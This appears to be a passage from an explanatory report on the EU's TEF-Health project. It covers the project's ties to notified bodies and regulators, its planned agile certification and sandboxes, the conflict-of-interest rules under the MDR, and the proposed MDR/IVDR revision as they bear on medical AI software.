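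TEF-Health had listed eleven success stories by June 2026 and presented none of them as an IVDR case. The closest, *Accelerating Urinary Tract Infection Prediction with AI*, describes technical help that CETIC gave Clinique Saint-Luc Bouge, a hospital in Namur, Belgium, with developing and validating prediction software. The IVDR may well apply if the software uses urine test results, but software that uses only symptoms and patient records would fall under the MDR. The client was also a hospital, not a company with a product to sell. Both laws allow a hospital, under certain conditions, to use a device without a CE marking if it makes the device only for its own patients.

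## How is TEF-Health tied to notified bodies and regulators, and what is agile certification?

Some of TEF-Health's partners belong to the same corporate groups as notified bodies, but the project still lists links with notified bodies as a goal for 2026-2027. It needs these links for agile certification, its name for a planned process in which development, testing and assessment overlap. As of early December 2026, TEF-Health does not appear to have published this process or the results of a pilot.

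### Partners and their notified bodies

TEF-Health describes TÜV, LNE and PTB as "state-designated testing organisations". This does not necessarily mean that all three are notified bodies, because states designate organisations for many other tasks too.

TÜV is a name shared by several independent German inspection companies. One of them, TÜV Nord, led TEF-Health's work package on certification in 2023, and its project lead reviewed the MDR chapter of the Namur lawyers' report. The group's notified body is TÜV NORD CERT GmbH, according to its *Specific certification conditions MDR* (2025). Gobert and colleagues name the partner only as "TÜV Nord", which could mean this company or a sister company. A manufacturer that hopes to get its certificate from TÜV NORD CERT should find out which company is the partner before buying any advice, because a notified body may not advise on a device it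 assesses.

The TÜV AI Lab, a joint venture of several TÜV companies, works on tests and criteria for AI. Neither it nor LNE is a notified body, but LNE's subsidiary GMED is.

PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, is a public authority for measurement and does not certify devices under the MDR. In the grant agreement, the consortium assigns metrology institutes to help define standards. PTB could, for instance, help laboratories agree on how to measure the error of a device that estimates blood pressure.

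The project's links with medical device authorities are weaker. TEF-Health's description of its partners does not mention the national authorities that supervise devices. None of the six members of its advisory board comes from such an authority or a notified body. The closest is Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science at the technical university in Dresden. The European Commission and the Berlin Senate help fund the project, but this gives them no role in assessing customers' devices. Cooperation with device authorities is therefore still a plan, and the project's roadmap has no date for it.

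### What would overlap

Dirk Schlesinger, then head of the TÜV AI Lab, explained agile certification in the HealthCapital interview *Ultimately, the goal is to bring health-innovations Made in Europe*, from the start of the project. In the usual process, he said, a company builds a product, someone audits it once it is ready, and then it is certified, and "overall it takes forever". TEF-Health wanted a process with steps that could run in parallel. That is complicated because it involves researchers, the manufacturer, an auditor and a certifier, who "has to be an independent third party". The project would bring them together and develop the process on real products.

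Schlesinger did not specify which steps would overlap, but the X-ray software from earlier sections provides a plausible example. In the usual order, the manufacturer finishes the software, tests it on 2,000 scans and submits its file. Months later, the notified body asks why the test included so few small tumours, and the manufacturer has to find more scans and repeat the test. In an overlapping process, the notified body would see the test plan before the hospital collected the scans. An auditor could examine the quality management system while the hospital ran the test.

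Most of the saving would come from finding mistakes early, when they are easier to fix. The notified body would still have to assess the final version, since a certificate would mean little if the software kept changing during the assessment. The audit and the documentation review usually run in parallel already.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In its grant agreement, quoted by Gobert and colleagues, the consortium calls regulatory sandboxes a "key component" of agile certification. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting for testing a new product under the supervision of public authorities before it is sold. Developers, authorities, notified bodies, clinicians, lawyers and citizens would meet there to create "innovative testing and validation tools" for specific uses of AI.

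The planned result is therefore a set of test methods. For the X-ray software, this could be an agreed collection of scans and an agreed way to count missed tumours. These methods might be worth more than a faster certificate for one company, because other manufacturers could use them too.

TEF-Health cannot open a sandbox alone, because under the AI Act public authorities set up and supervise them. The lawyers therefore expected TEF-Health to offer its tests inside the authorities' sandboxes. The proposal for the Act would also let developers in a sandbox use personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only under certain conditions and for aims such as detecting disease. A start-up could then train its software on scans that a hospital had made to treat patients.

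Under Article 57 of the adopted AI Act, the authority writes an exit report when a company leaves the sandbox, and notified bodies must take the report positively into account. This could speed up the AI Act part of the assessment, but the notified body would still have to check the clinical evidence under the MDR.

### Progress by December 2026

In its roadmap, TEF-Health plans an "exemplary agile certification process aligned with the MDR" for 2026-2027. "Exemplary" probably means the process will serve as a worked example. The project also plans to form links with notified bodies and run demonstrations with small companies in those two years.

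One of those years is almost over, and the project's funding ends in December 2027. A pilot may be under way without any public report. The CardioAI case does not count as one because it followed the usual sequence. The notified body raised its objections first, and a TEF-Health partner then helped to answer them.

The project spent its first years on other groundwork. It scheduled market analyses in neurotechnology, cancer, cardiovascular disease and intensive care for 2023, service catalogues for 2024, and price lists and quality criteria for data and algorithms for 2025-2026. Companies needed the catalogues and prices before they could buy anything, but leaving the notified bodies until the end seems risky. If they reject the process in late 2027, the project will have little time to change it. TEF-Health also plans to publish standards for AI in medical devices from 2028, after the current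 funding ends.

### Advisers and assessors in one network

Annex VII of the MDR prohibits a notified body from offering consultancy on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices it assesses. The ban covers advice to the manufacturer, its suppliers and its competitors. A notified body also may not have links to an organisation that offers such consultancy. Someone who has advised a manufacturer and then joins a notified body may not assess that manufacturer's devices for three years.

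Some TEF-Health partners help to write technical documentation, while others belong to groups that certify devices. Agile certification would bring advisers and assessors even closer together, because the notified body would get involved while the manufacturer was still making decisions about the product.

The MDR allows a notified body to exchange technical information and regulatory guidance with an applicant. In 2022 the Medical Device Coordination Group encouraged "structured dialogue" before and during an assessment and said that it was not consultancy, provided the notified body stayed independent. A notified body can therefore tell the maker of the X-ray software that its test plan includes too few small tumours to support its claims. But if the notified body writes a better plan itself, it will later be judging its own work. No rule can fully remove the risk that an assessor who has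 discussed a product with its makers for a year will find it harder to reject.

The case of Median Technologies shows how close the two roles can come. LNE reviewed the company's development process under a TEF-Health service with "consulting" in its name, and GMED later certified its quality management system. GMED did not necessarily break the rules, since LNE may have pointed out weaknesses without advising on how to fix them, and GMED did its own assessment years later. Still, a hospital buying Median's software could reasonably ask how the two organisations kept their work separate.

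One answer is to use separate legal entities, staff and clients for advice and certification. Separate legal entities alone are not enough, because the MDR's ban extends to links with consultancies, and a notified body must also make sure that its owners and subsidiaries do not affect its judgement. Separate staff would prevent advisers from assessing clients they had advised. The safest rule would bar a group from certifying the device of a manufacturer it has advised through TEF-Health. But notified bodies are scarce, so a manufacturer that had to avoid one might wait longer for another.

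TEF-Health does not appear to have published any such safeguards. Gobert and colleagues list independence among the requirements for conformity assessment bodies but do not explain how the partners should keep advice and assessment apart. Notified bodies must already follow the MDR's rules, and national authorities supervise them. TÜV NORD CERT's conditions for customers, for example, include a section on access for these authorities. Even so, TEF-Health could easily write a short rule on who may advise and certify the same client, and it should publish one before it starts a pilot.

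### New deadlines from February 2027

The Commission's May 2026 regulation, with its time limits and pauses for notified bodies, applies from 25 February 2027. *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the Commission acted because notified bodies had interpreted the rules in "inconsistent and divergent" ways and had taken different amounts of time for the same work.

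The regulation makes the existing sequence more predictable but not agile. The first time limit starts when the notified body receives a complete application, so most of the overlap that TEF-Health wants would have to happen before then. A company that submits a half-finished file, hoping to finish it during the assessment, could use up the pauses it is allowed for answering.

Manufacturers should also get better quotations. Notified bodies have differed widely in how they prepare them, and some companies could not estimate the total cost. The regulation specifies the minimum information a notified body must ask for before quoting a price. TEF-Health's advisers could help start-ups collect this information. From 1 January 2028, notified bodies must also publish annual reports on their activities. If the reports include the length of assessments, TEF-Health could check whether its customers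 complete their assessments faster than others.

Notified bodies already treat the time before an application as part of the certification process. In July 2026 their association, Team-NB, adopted the consensus document *MDR Certification Process (including Pre-application, Application and Post Application phases)* (2026). An agile process could start in the pre-application phase without any change in the law.

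### The proposed revision of the MDR and IVDR

The European Commission proposed larger changes in December 2025. The table compares those that matter most for agile certification with the current rules.

| Subject | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early dialogue with a notified body | Guidance encourages it | A legal basis, with documented procedures |
| Review of a file in stages | No general route | Rolling review for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions |
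| Changes after certification | The notified body reviews planned substantial changes | Some changes need no notice or no approval, and both sides can agree a change plan in advance |
| Validity of certificates | At most five years | No general limit, but periodic reviews |
| Sandboxes | Under the AI Act | Also under the MDR and IVDR |
| Classes IIa, IIb, B and C | Notified body assesses the device or a sample of the range | Less involvement of notified bodies |

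Rolling review comes closest to what Schlesinger described, but few companies could use it. An expert panel would first have to accept the device as a breakthrough or as a device for a rare condition. Software that sorts chest X-rays, which many companies already sell, would probably not qualify. Early dialogue would help far more of TEF-Health's customers, and a legal basis for it would reassure notified bodies that worry about their advice counting as consultancy.

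The Commission also wants to accept a wider range of clinical data and promote computer-based testing, which could make the results of TEF-Health's virtual tests more useful. But it would also put some software in lower risk classes. A company whose software moved to class I usually wouldn't need a notified body, so it wouldn't need agile certification either.

The proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. The MDR and IVDR are now in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so manufacturers must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. The Commission proposed moving both laws to Section B. Most of the Act would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the EU would have to write any AI requirements into the device rules. The AI Act's sandboxes would be open to medical devices only after the EU had added those requirements, which makes the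 proposed MDR sandboxes more important.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) was sceptical, and its proposed amendments called for stable legislation and more guidance "without changing current frameworks". The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act also kept the Act's requirements for medical devices. TEF-Health therefore has to design its process without knowing which law will contain the AI requirements.

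None of this was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, and Redacción Médica expected the full Parliament to vote that month. According to the French Sénat, the Commission wanted a political agreement by the end of 2026, with the support of the Cypriot and Irish presidencies of the Council. That now looks unlikely, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text. TEF-Health's funding may end before it can try the new routes.

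### Faster routes or strict checks?

Gilbert, the regulatory scientist on TEF-Health's advisory board, considers the EU framework too rigid for AI. The best argument for this view is that slow assessment of updates can also harm patients. Suppose the maker of the X-ray software discovers that it misses tumours on images from one make of scanner, and retrains it within a week. If this is a substantial change, hospitals could still be using the worse version for the four months that the notified body may take to assess the new one.

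Others want simpler rules for different reasons. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. In *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe says it wants the EU to join an international programme in which one audit of a quality management system counts in several countries. This would spare manufacturers repeated audits but do little for a start-up that sells only in Europe.

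The TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, defends strict assessment. In *Medizinprodukte*, it accuses the Commission of giving up the precautionary principle by largely abolishing unannounced audits and reducing other controls. It also criticised the Parliament committee's position, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from audits, just as MedTech Europe's members save money when there are fewer of them. But the warning deserves attention, because a fault in AI software can affect every hospital that installs the same version, and retraining that fixes the software for one scanner can make its results worse on another.

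The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, takes a middle position. It welcomes the simplification but wants more predictable certification and no new differences between notified bodies. Agile certification could fit with this, because it changes when the checks happen without necessarily reducing their number. The proposal to involve notified bodies less in the middle risk classes is harder to defend for diagnostic AI, since many diagnostic AI products are in those classes.

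The change plan in the Commission's proposal would answer much of Gilbert's objection without giving up independent assessment. The maker of the X-ray software and its notified body could agree in advance that the maker may retrain the software for new scanners. The maker could release an update only if the new version missed no more tumours than the old one, overall and in each important group of patients. A TEF-Health hospital could keep the test images away from the developers and run the comparison for each update.
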